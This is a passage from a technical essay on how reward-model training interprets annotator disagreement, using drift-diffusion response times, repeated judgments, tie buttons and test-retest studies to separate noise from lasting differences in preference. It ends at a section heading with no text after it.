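The better fit that Fiebig and colleagues reported is still useful for prediction. Keane and Wasi's *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2013) found that no model was best everywhere, but the Fiebig model and two others typically beat both normal mixed logit and models with discrete types. This supports using flexible distributions, but it doesn't show that the multiplier measures randomness.

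A common scale cancels out of any ratio of weights. In *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, Hess (2026) gives the example that income changes how much a traveller would pay to save an hour if it multiplies only the weight on cost, but not if it multiplies every weight. Similarly, a developer can estimate, without knowing λ, how much extra length an annotator will accept for one more correct fact.

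An analyst needs information beyond the choices to estimate λ itself. Hess and Rose suggest linking scale to measurable facts about the person or the setting, or adding a separate measurement, such as how engaged people were with the survey. They warn that a link to personal characteristics can still pick up differences in taste. That warning applies to the PRISM estimates described earlier, in which λ rose with age.

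### A dissenter whom the model takes for careless

Many reward models avoid the ambiguity by giving everyone the same rewards and letting only λ vary. Suppose the shared reward gap is 2 on every pair, and that Ivo is a careful annotator with λ = 1 whose own gaps are also 2. On 70% of pairs he agrees with the shared ranking, and on the other 30% he holds the opposite view. He picks the response he prefers σ(2) = 88% of the time, so his chance of picking the one with the higher shared reward is

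0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 65%.

If a model assumes the annotator has the shared rewards, only λ can account for the 65%. Solving σ(2λ) = 0.65 gives λ ≈ 0.31.

Repeating questions would expose the error. Ivo would give the same answer twice to a repeated question with probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 79%, while someone with the shared rewards and λ = 0.31 would do so 55% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of dissent.

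| Pairs on which Ivo dissents | Fitted λ | Agreement with himself that the fitted λ implies | His actual agreement with himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 79% | 79% |
| 10% | 0.71 | 69% | 79% |
| 30% | 0.31 | 55% | 79% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 79% |
| 70% | −0.31 | 55% | 79% |

The low λ also reduces Ivo's influence on the reward model. By the information formula in the section on quantal response, his choice between two closely matched responses counts about a tenth as much as one from an annotator with λ = 1. His choices count for less on every pair, including the 70% on which he shares the common view.

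At 70% dissent the fitted λ is negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that allow a negative λ so that they can use the votes of annotators who deliberately reverse their answers. Such a model would count Ivo's vote for B as evidence for A, although he sincerely prefers B. Reversing the sign of every reward and every λ in these models leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to choose between the two solutions by assuming, for example, that most annotators are reliable.

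Crowd-BT, which gives each annotator a probability of reporting a comparison correctly, does no better. When Ivo dissents on 30% of pairs, his estimated reliability is exactly 0.7, so the model treats all of his dissent as error.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assigns a reliability weight to each comparison instead of each person. The weight is the probability that the recorded choice matches the true preference, so a weight of one half means the choice carries no information. If every comparison's weight could vary freely, the model could explain any data. The method therefore assumes that most comparisons are reliable and uses a penalty so that only the minority that doesn't fit loses weight. Ivo would keep his influence on the pairs where he agrees with others, but the method would probably discount his dissenting votes.

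A large improvement in fit doesn't rule out this mistake. In the Danish data, letting only scale vary raised the log-likelihood by 1,121 over a model in which everyone was identical, with just one extra parameter. But a model with correlated tastes raised it by another 931. The scale-only model also cut the estimated value of an hour of travel time from 37.91 to 8.65 kroner.

### Pairs that are hard to compare

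Noise can also belong to the pair. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare, while two from different brands with different speeds and storage are hard, even if one is clearly better overall. One way to model this is to divide the reward gap by a difficulty c(A,B):

P(A beats B) = σ(λ(r(A) − r(B)) / c(A,B)).

If annotators choose A 70% of the time, the gap between A and B could be 0.85 with a difficulty of 1, or 1.7 with a difficulty of 2. In the second case, choosing B loses twice as much. Difficulty also distorts comparisons between annotators, because an annotator who gets harder prompts will appear to have a lower λ.

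Choices on overlapping pairs can provide evidence about which pairs are harder to compare. If all pairs are equally easy to compare, a person's choice probabilities depend only on where the two responses sit on one scale. This property is called simple scalability, and the Bradley-Terry model has it. If this person picks A over B and B over C more often than not, A and C are at least as far apart on the scale as either of the other pairs, so the person must pick A over C at least as often as they pick A over B or B over C.

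Pooled choices often violate this rule. Differences in λ can't be the cause if everyone has the same rewards, because the rule holds for each person and therefore for their average. The violations must come from difficulty, differences in taste or sampling error. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, tested whether differences between people are enough to explain the violations.

Her example comes from an experiment by the economist John Clithero, in which 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. An analyst might conclude that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. Si shows that four groups with fixed rankings produce the same percentages:

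- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks;
- 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's;
- 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat;
- 3% rank KitKat first, then Fruit Snacks, then M&M's.

Si's general test checks whether the pooled percentages could be a weighted average of the choices of people who each satisfy simple scalability, whatever their tastes and noise levels. She applied it to the snack data and to 192,000 judgments about which of two distorted images looked more like an original. The table shows how often each explanation failed on sets of five options. The last column gives the share of randomly generated choice patterns that the explanation could fit, so a lower share means a stricter explanation.

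| Explanation | Fails on snacks | Fails on images | Fits random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical people, equal difficulty | 99.0% | 92.6% | 0.002% |
| Identical people, difficulty varies freely | 26.4% | 7.3% | 11.7% |
| Different people, equal difficulty | 0% | 0.7% | 4.8% |

Differences between people explained the choices better than difficulty did, even though the theory based on them is stricter. These failure rates are exaggerated because they treat the observed percentages as exact, and a percentage based on 31 people can easily be off by nine points. Si's formal test on the image data, which allows for sampling error, rejected the explanation based on different people in only 66 of the 174,720 sets.

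This doesn't rule out varying difficulty, which may exist alongside differences in taste. But the snack experiment also provided independent evidence of differences in taste. In a separate task, each person compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. Of the 31 people, 26 never changed their answer about Fruit Snacks or about M&M's. Nine of them always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six always had the reverse order. Under a model with shared rewards, at least one of these groups must have made the same mistake every time.

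Some patterns would point to difficulty in comparing the responses. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. If people followed fixed rankings, at most 10% could prefer B to A and at most 10% could prefer C to B, so at least 80% would prefer A to C. Si shows that no mixture of people who satisfy simple scalability can produce the 60%. The test requires comparisons among at least three responses, so it can't be used on datasets with only two responses per prompt.

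### What response times add

An annotation interface can record how long each choice takes, which gives information beyond the choice itself. Psychologists often analyse such times with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person starts undecided and gathers noisy evidence that moves a running total towards A or B. The average speed of this movement, the drift v, is the reward gap between the responses. The person chooses A when the total reaches the threshold b, and B when it reaches −b.

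The chance of choosing A is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry form with 2b in place of λ. A cautious person with a high threshold b chooses more consistently. As before, choices alone identify only the product of b and v.

Decision times help distinguish an annotator's caution, b, from the strength of their preference, v. The average time to a decision is (b/v) tanh(bv), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. An annotator with b = 1 and v = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and so does a more cautious annotator with a weaker preference, with b = 2 and v = 0.5. But the first takes 0.76 units of time on average, and the second takes 3.05. With enough timed choices from one person, a developer could estimate both b and v.

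Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, apply the idea to anonymous data, where each person may make only one choice. They estimate the average reward gap, which no method can always recover from anonymous choices alone. They score each choice for A as positive and each choice for B as negative, multiply the score by a weight that is large for very fast answers and close to zero for slow ones, and take the average. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting rule makes this average correct for every possible mix of preferences. The rule depends on b, which they estimate mainly from the fastest responses.

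In simulations that follow the drift-diffusion model, their error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the Bradley-Terry error levelled off above zero. They also tested their method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment the same day and a payment of 10 after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of the weights from fitting Bradley-Terry to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the direction of their estimate was about 4° from the target's, compared with 6 to 7° for pooled Bradley-Terry.

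The gain is real but small, and the problem has only two features. The experiment also can't show that response times separate care from strength of preference. Each person's Bradley-Terry weights already include their λ, so people who chose more consistently have more influence on the target.

The theory assumes that all annotators share one threshold, which Echenique and colleagues equate with giving everyone the same λ. They prove that if thresholds differ, the estimate of b tends towards the lowest threshold in the population, so a few annotators who click almost at random would set the value for everyone. They suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as people doing the same kind of task. With linked data and enough choices per person, each annotator could be treated as a separate group.

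Reading time also complicates the use of response times. *ResponseRank* uses response times to train reward models and relies on the same link between strong preferences and quick decisions, but an annotator comparing two long answers may spend most of the time reading. Echenique and colleagues show that even a constant reading time invalidates their basic estimate of b. They correct for a delay that is the same for everyone and leave varying delays to future work.

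Even a perfect fit of the drift-diffusion model would not put everyone's rewards on a common scale, because the model sets the noise in the evidence to the same level for every person. Someone who has strong preferences but reads poorly, and so gathers noisier evidence, will look like someone with weaker preferences and a lower threshold. Response times can separate caution from the quality of the evidence, but the drift still combines strength of preference with reading skill.

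## What repeated judgments and ties add

Response times help only if the developer has the right model of how people reach decisions. Asking an annotator the same question twice, or offering a "no preference" button, lets the developer assume much less. Saravanan and colleagues worked out what each adds for a single pair of responses, using a model without the Bradley-Terry rule or rewards of any kind.

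### Three numbers for one pair

Each time an annotator looks at a pair, they prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference. In the model, each annotator has their own fixed probabilities for these outcomes. Anything lasting about the annotator can affect these probabilities, including their values and how they understood the instructions.

Two numbers then describe a person. The first, a, is the chance that they have no strict preference, and the second, m, is the chance that they prefer A minus the chance that they prefer B. Someone who prefers A half the time, prefers B 20% of the time and otherwise has no preference has a = 0.3 and m = 0.3.

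Three numbers describe the population:

- the average preference μ is the average of m;
- persistent disagreement τ is the variance of m between people;
- α is the average of a, or the share of judgments with no strict preference behind them.

If p is a person's chance of voting for A when the interface forces a choice, then m = 2p − 1, so τ is four times the variance of p.

### Why forced choices reveal only the average

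The model assumes that people with no preference flip a fair coin when they have to choose. As before, a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1. The coin flips average zero, so a person's average vote is m, and the average vote of randomly chosen people is μ. Since each vote is +1 or −1, A wins with probability (1 + μ)/2.

If every vote comes from a different person, the votes are independent, and the probability of any set of votes depends only on μ. Two populations with the same μ therefore produce the same distribution of votes, whatever their τ and α.

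Two inequalities limit what τ and α can be:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Nobody can lean towards a response more often than they have a preference, so |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging over people gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α, which is the first inequality. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. The variance τ is that average minus μ², so subtracting μ² from both sides gives the second inequality.

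Every combination within these limits describes some possible population. τ is zero if everyone is identical, and it reaches its upper limit when a share α of people always flip coins and everyone else always makes the same choice. Mixing those two populations in different proportions gives every value in between.

For a 70/30 vote, μ is 0.4 and the possible values form a four-sided region. Three of its corners are the wavering, split and indifferent populations from the first section. At the fourth corner, α is 0.6 and τ is 0. Each person in this population, which we call "unsure", has no preference on 60% of viewings and prefers A on the rest.

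### Asking the same person twice

If votes are coded as +1 and −1, the product of two votes is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The probability that they differ is therefore (1 − m)/2, where m is the average product.

Votes from two different people are independent and each averages μ, so their product averages μ². For one person asked twice, the model assumes that the two votes are independent given that person's probabilities. Each averages m, so the product averages m² for that person and μ² + τ across the population. This gives

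P(two people disagree) = (1 − μ²)/2

P(one person disagrees with themselves) = (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

Subtracting how often people contradict themselves from how often they contradict each other gives τ/2, so a developer can measure persistent disagreement, τ, by doubling the difference.

The table applies this to the 70/30 vote. Its last column gives the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the interface offered that option.

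| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | τ | "No preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0% |
| Split | 42% | 0% | 0.84 | 0% |
| Indifferent | 42% | 30% | 0.24 | 60% |
| Unsure | 42% | 42% | 0 | 60% |

In every row, two people disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. In the indifferent population, the 40% who always choose A never contradict themselves and the 60% who flip coins do so half the time, so the overall rate of self-contradiction is 30%. Doubling the gap between 42% and 30% gives a τ of 0.24.

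Repeated judgments don't determine α. Even when μ and τ are known, α can be anywhere between zero and the smaller of 1 − |μ| and 1 − μ² − τ. In the split population that upper limit is zero, because people who never change their answer can't be answering at random. In the other three populations it is 60%. Someone whose answers look random may have no preference, or may have a real preference that changes from one viewing to the next.

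τ also includes lasting differences that have nothing to do with taste. Take the earlier population that shares one reward function, with half the people at λ = 0.5 and half at λ = 3.5. At a reward gap of 2, they choose A 73.1% and 99.9% of the time, which gives a τ of 0.07 even though everyone prefers A. Saravanan and colleagues add that annotators who interpret a task differently will also raise τ.

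### Adding a "no preference" button

If the interface has a "no preference" button and people use it exactly when they have no strict preference, the share who press it is α, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is μ. But the button gives no information about τ. The wavering and split populations would both give 70% A and 30% B, and the indifferent and unsure populations would both give 40% A and 60% "no preference". Distinguishing all four populations takes both repeated judgments and the button.

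Asking people the same question twice with the tie button available shows whether the same people press it each time. Everyone who presses it the first time will press it again in the indifferent population, compared with 60% of them in the unsure population.

Annotators differ in how readily they declare a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, reports tie rates from 0% to 25.7% across annotators. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which the paper interprets as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But the annotator who never declared a tie may have been guessing on some pairs. A measured α therefore partly reflects how large a difference annotators need to see before they choose.

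A single tie button also combines different answers. People may press it because the responses are equally good, because they can't compare them, or because they would rather not say. Saravanan and colleagues show that data from one button identify only the total share of these answers, and that separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" identify the share of each.

Without a tie button, the result depends on people with no preference being equally likely to choose either response. Suppose the interface always shows A first, 30% of people prefer B, nobody prefers A, and the remaining 70% have no preference and click the first response. The vote is 70/30 for A, although everyone with a preference prefers B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if the developer doesn't know how people break ties, forced choices don't identify even μ. Repeating the comparison in the same order would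 make things worse, because people who always click the first response would appear to have a stable preference for A. If the interface randomises the order at each showing, these people's votes become fair coin flips, as the model assumes.

### Tests on simulated annotators

Saravanan and colleagues checked their results on simulated data. They first built populations across the whole region for μ = 0.4 and drew 100,000 forced choices from each. The average vote was almost the same in every population.

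The main experiment tested whether a developer could choose the right action. The rule was to query further if α exceeded 0.15, to personalise if only τ did, and otherwise to treat the disagreement as noise and average it away. The simulation had 120 pairs of responses for each action, with τ = α = 0.02 where averaging was right, τ = 0.35 where personalising was right, and α = 0.35 where a further query was right. All three groups had the same values of μ, so their forced choices looked alike.

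Each pair received 512 single votes, between 2 and 64 repeats, and the same number of answers with a "no preference" button. With single votes alone, the rule did no better than chance. Adding only repeats still led it to classify pairs that needed a further query as noise, and adding only the button led it to classify pairs that needed personalising as noise. With both, it recovered all three actions.

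It still made mistakes with a realistic number of repeats. Saravanan and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.12 on τ with 64 repeats, so roughly one in seven of the pairs with only noise would appear to need personalising. With 16 repeats, about three in ten would.

These experiments test the theory on simulated people who follow the model exactly. The simulated people never remember their first answer or press a button by mistake. None of the experiments trains a reward model.

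### How many repeats it takes

Suppose a developer wants a 95% chance of choosing the right action for one pair, and τ and α are each at least 0.1 from their thresholds. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the following numbers are enough:

| Type of answer | Formula | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person judges the pair twice | (32/0.1²) × log(6/0.05) | 15,300 |
| One person judges it once | (128/0.1²) × log(6/0.05) | 61,300 |
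| One person answers with a "no preference" button | (2/0.1²) × log(6/0.05) | 960 |

A developer who wanted to get 1,000 pairs right at once would need 37,400 repeats for each.

These numbers are much higher than necessary. The proof requires an estimate of τ within 0.05 of the truth when 0.1 would be enough, splits that allowance between two separate estimates, and uses an inequality that holds for any bounded data. Calculating the variance exactly gives a smaller number. With n repeats, the average product of a person's two votes has a standard error of at most 1/√n. If many single votes have already estimated μ precisely, about 380 repeats give a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.1 for τ. That is a fortieth of the number the proof requires, but 380 people would still have to judge one pair twice, and most pairs in training data get a single vote.

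Having few single votes also biases the simplest estimate of τ. Squaring an uncertain estimate of μ overstates μ² on average, so the estimate of τ is too low by (1 − μ²)/n, where n is now the number of single votes. With ten votes and a 70/30 population, the bias is 0.084. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction that removes it.

If the developer needs only the average τ, pooling across pairs takes far fewer judgments. One person judges each pair twice and a second person judges it once. The developer estimates each pair's τ by subtracting the first person's disagreement with themselves (0 or 1) from the disagreement between the two people (0 or 1) and doubling the result. This estimate is unbiased but very noisy, with a variance of up to 2. Averaging it over about 770 pairs, or 2,300 judgments in total, gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.1.

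But the average may hide what the developer needs to know. Suppose every pair draws a 70/30 vote and the average τ is 0.24. Every pair might have an indifferent population, or two pairs in seven might be completely split while the rest show only wavering. Pooling within groups of similar prompts, such as medical questions or requests for poems, is a compromise that assumes τ is similar within each group.

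Another option is to pool data from a small panel of judges who answer many questions repeatedly. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) does this with a model that gives each judge a sensitivity to the consensus ranking, much like λ, and also lets judges differ in systematic ways that no change in sensitivity could explain. The panel can stay small because the estimates improve as the same judges repeat more comparisons. However, the estimates rely on the assumption that differences between judges have a simple structure, and they describe the panel, which may not resemble the wider population.

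### Two labels from one person

Shirali and colleagues use linked labels for a different purpose, which is to correct the training of a single model for a mixed population. Let d be a person's reward gap between A and B, d̄ the average gap and V the variance of the gap between people. Standard training treats the pooled chance of choosing A as σ(d̄). A better approximation is

P(A beats B) ≈ σ(d̄) + ½σ″(d̄)V,

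where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, which measures how sharply the curve bends. When A is better on average, σ″ is negative, so differences between people pull the vote towards an even split.

A developer has to know V to use this correction. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that learn by summing a loss over individual comparisons, as most practical training does, can't learn V from anonymous comparisons, because they depend on the population only through the average chance of choosing each response.

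Two labels from each person are enough, and they can be about different prompts. The developer trains a second model on these linked labels to predict the chance that one person chooses a particular response in both comparisons. They then give this model the same pair twice. If p is a person's chance of choosing A, the model's answer estimates the average of p². Call this J₁. Next, they give it the pair alongside the same pair with the responses swapped, which estimates the average of p(1 − p). Call this J₂. The sum J₁ + J₂ is the average of p, so

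variance of p = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².

With no ties, this is τ/4. The last step converts it into a variance of rewards. Near d̄, a small change in the reward gap changes p by σ′(d̄) times that change, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, so V is approximately the variance of p divided by σ′(d̄)².

Suppose half the population has a reward gap of 2 and half has a gap of 0. The average gap and the true V are then both 1. The first half chooses A 88.1% of the time and the second half 50%, so the variance of p is 0.036 and the estimated V is 0.94. The predicted vote for A is 73.1% without the correction and 68.8% with it. The true figure is 69.0%.

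The approximation becomes inaccurate when people disagree strongly. If the two halves have gaps of 6 and −4, the average is still 1 and V is 25, but the method estimates 6.2. The corresponding chances, 99.8% and 1.8%, are so close to their limits that they hardly change as preferences get stronger.

Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, so the method is easier to use than full repeats and avoids the problem of annotators remembering their earlier answers. But if the training data contain no repeated pairs, the second model has to extrapolate from people's choices on different pairs to what would happen on a repeat.

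Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three equally common preference types. Standard training favoured a compromise between the two options with the highest average reward. With the correction at its theoretical strength, training favoured those two options instead, and stronger corrections worked better still.

### Memory and changes of mind

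The formula for τ assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, apart from their lasting preferences. Memory can break this assumption. If a share c of people simply copy their first answer, a developer will measure

τ + c(1 − μ² − τ)

instead of τ. In the wavering population, where the true value is zero, the measured value would be 0.84c. Remembered answers make noise look like lasting disagreement.

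In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) repeated an early question at the end of a web survey, an average of 20 minutes and 127 questions later. When asked to reproduce their earlier answer, 60% of people did so correctly. The researchers attributed 17% to memory. The others who were correct could have held the same opinion or guessed. Recall didn't fall as the gap grew longer, or when people spent a minute judging whether sentences were grammatical, a task designed to disrupt memory.

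If 17% of annotators copied their first answer, the measured τ in the wavering population would be 0.14, almost enough to cross the threshold for personalising in the simulation by Saravanan and colleagues. In the indifferent population it would rise from 0.24 to 0.34. The true effect may be smaller, because annotators who can recall an answer may not copy it. Two long responses may also be harder to remember than a survey question, or easier if they are more distinctive.

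A longer gap between repeated questions reduces the effect of memory. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, asked members of a German panel to recall their answers to environmental questions from four months earlier. Some could, but far fewer than in studies that repeat a question within one survey, and the researchers concluded that memory poses little risk after four months or more. To separate memory from stable opinion, they first asked people whether they remembered their answer. People who said no could still repeat it correctly by luck or because their opinion hadn't changed, so any higher success rate among those who said yes is a rough measure of memory. A developer could likewise ask annotators whether they remember their earlier judgment.

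But a long gap gives people time to change their minds, which biases τ the other way. Suppose that in the split population, 5% of people move from A to B and 5% from B to A before the second session. The vote is still 70/30, but 10% of people now answer differently in the two sessions, and the measured τ falls from 0.84 to 0.64. The lower figure is correct for preferences that lasted between the sessions, but it understates how much people disagreed on either day.

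Some decision researchers handle this with "true-and-error" models, which require people to answer each question twice in one session and again in a later one. The models assume that a person's true preference stays the same within a session, so any contradiction there is an error. If people make an error 10% of the time, their two answers in one session differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If answers from different sessions differ 25% of the time, about 11% of people must have changed their preference, because people whose preference changed give different answers 82% of the time and everyone else does so 18% of the time.

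Critics argued that a model that lets true preferences change between sessions can't be tested. Birnbaum replied that such changes leave a recognisable pattern in people's answers, so the model can detect them and still be tested. The *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* reports 48 simulations, some of which let true preferences change within a session, contrary to the model's assumption. The method still estimated the parameters well. The simulations addressed changing preferences, not memory, and annotators are most likely to remember their earlier answer when a question is repeated within a session.

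## How consistent annotators are when asked again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), ten of the 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. The study tests whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Each person judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer drew on personal details and the other didn't. The options were A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better and B much better.

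The ten people favoured the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, a test-retest agreement of 68.0%. When they had first called a response much better, they favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had first called it slightly better, they favoured it again in 17 of 29 (58.6%).

Quantal response predicts this order, because people should waver more when the reward gap is small. But the sample is too small to confirm it. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would be 57% to 79% for overall agreement and −7 to 37 points for the 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences. The true intervals are wider because only ten people made the choices.

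The 24 mismatches may also include moves to "about the same", which the researchers didn't count separately from reversals. Someone who pressed the five buttons at random on the second visit would match their earlier side 40% of the time. Without a middle button, 68% agreement is what we would expect from someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time.

These figures can't show how much of the disagreement between people lasts, because nobody else judged the same pairs. The researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a "much better" judgment. Those judgments were more consistent, but the 72.8% accuracy doesn't cover closer comparisons.

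### Repeated choices between patients and gambles

Larger studies of repeated choices mostly come from outside chatbot research. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that, among Chatbot Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, over 99.9% of the combinations of a prompt and a model pair occurred only once.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one is available. Eight features described each patient, such as years of life gained, number of child dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' sides to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and finished at least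 three sessions.

On average, people departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. This measure makes people look more consistent than test-retest agreement does. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time gives different answers on two viewings 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A person who guessed on all six viewings would depart from their usual choice only 34% of the time on average, because the more frequent answer counts as the usual one even if it was more frequent by chance.

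The study also provides a fairly clean test of quantal response. Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices on the comparisons that were not repeated, then used it to estimate how close the two patients in each repeated pair were in that person's preferences. People changed their answers more often on the pairs the model scored as close. The result isn't circular, because the closeness estimates came from other choices.

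Some of the variation looked more like change than noise. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's choices, and models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. People who were stable on both measures tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which from choices alone. A developer would want to keep the later choices if people had worked out what mattered to them, but not if they were tired.

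Economists found similar rates when people chose between gambles. In an experiment published in 1994, John Hey and Chris Orme had 80 people make the same 100 choices on two occasions, and about a quarter of the answers changed. In 1997, Parker Ballinger and Nathaniel Wilcox reported that people switched about a fifth of the time. These gambles had stated prizes and odds, so vague instructions can't explain much of the inconsistency.

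### How much disagreement lasts

Language researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported doing so. More than half of those were about machine translation, and most repeated the questions within one session.

They then ran their own test on four tasks. Annotators judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or neutral, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a phrase referred to anything. For each task, the researchers chose 50 items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Thirty people started, and 16 came back two weeks later to finish all four tasks.

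In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 22 German speakers fluent in English to label 96 texts that might be hate speech, and to label them again two to eight weeks later.

Both studies measured how often people agreed with each other and with themselves. As in the previous section, subtracting self-disagreement from the disagreement between people gives the persistent disagreement, and dividing that by the disagreement between people gives the persistent share. The table also includes the most evenly split pair of kidney patients from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller forerunner in which people saw each repeated pair up to 20 times in two weeks. The self-disagreement figure for that pair is an estimate from the average and spread of individual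 stability.

| Task | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Share of disagreement that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 15% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 41.4% | 27.4% | 34% |
| Whether a phrase refers to anything | 23.8% | 19.5% | 18% |
| Hate speech | 35.8% | 25.5% | 29% |
| Which patient gets the kidney | 50% | about 20% | about 60% |

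In the language tasks, roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of the disagreement between people would also appear if one person answered twice, so a developer who attributed all of it to differences in values would be wrong about that portion. In the kidney study, most of the disagreement lasted when people were asked again, and about 55% of it lasted on the two other contested pairs. On three pairs chosen to be uncontroversial, people stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time.

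The samples are small, so the differences between the language tasks may be chance. The contrast with the kidney choices is larger, but it could have several causes. People who had seen a pair up to 20 times may have remembered it or settled on a rule. A list of patient features is also easier to compare than two ambiguous texts. In addition, the four tasks in *Consistency is Key* used only texts that had already caused trouble.

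Annotators varied widely around these averages. In the hate-speech study, individuals agreed with themselves between 20.0% and 91.6% of the time. Random answers would match about 50% of the time, so the person at 20% must have answered very differently in the two rounds rather than at random. The group's majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of texts, compared with 74.5% for the average individual. Averaging usually improves stability in this way, but the majority label can still leave out a minority whose views are also stable.

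*Consistency is Key* also proposes a way to classify individual items. If people disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item is subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, it is ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled. To test this, two researchers read the items and marked each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They barely agreed on some tasks, and their marks didn't explain the agreement rates. The scheme may still be right, since each item's rates are rough with only 16 annotators, but the researchers couldn't confirm by reading an item why people had disagreed about it.

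### Answers without opinions behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when some people were asked the same political question at different times, their answers were close to random. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Later researchers suggested that people give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

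A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, based on whatever the question brings to their attention. The psychologist Paul Slovic described the idea in a 1995 article, drawing partly on preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher when they score the two separately. The person has reasons for the answer, but a different wording could bring other reasons to mind.

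Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much RLHF data consists of such answers, and that developers should check whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. They looked for evidence in two public datasets, PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

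Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to repeat questions, so the researchers looked for similar prompts. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matched prompts whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

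These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the others, people scored two different responses and may have had good reasons to score them differently.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that three of those pairs made the same request in different words, and they expected the prompts in the other four to differ in harmfulness. For example, they thought a question about what personal details a school keeps on its pupils should count as more harmful than one about how it records grades. By their later classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed in the direction they expected.

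An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. The researchers don't explain the difference. The number of pairs is close to the 42,306 comparisons that Liu, Lu and Sun made from competing responses in PRISM. The 43,933 pairs may therefore consist mostly of scores that one person gave to competing answers to the same prompt, which should differ.

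The three reworded pairs in PluriHarms provide better evidence. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On average, people rated the first version of the reactor request 15 points more harmful, so the wording affected the group as a whole. In each of the other two pairs, both versions had almost the same average, so the differences between a person's two ratings could be noise or that person's reaction to the wording.

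### Sorting 44 contradictions

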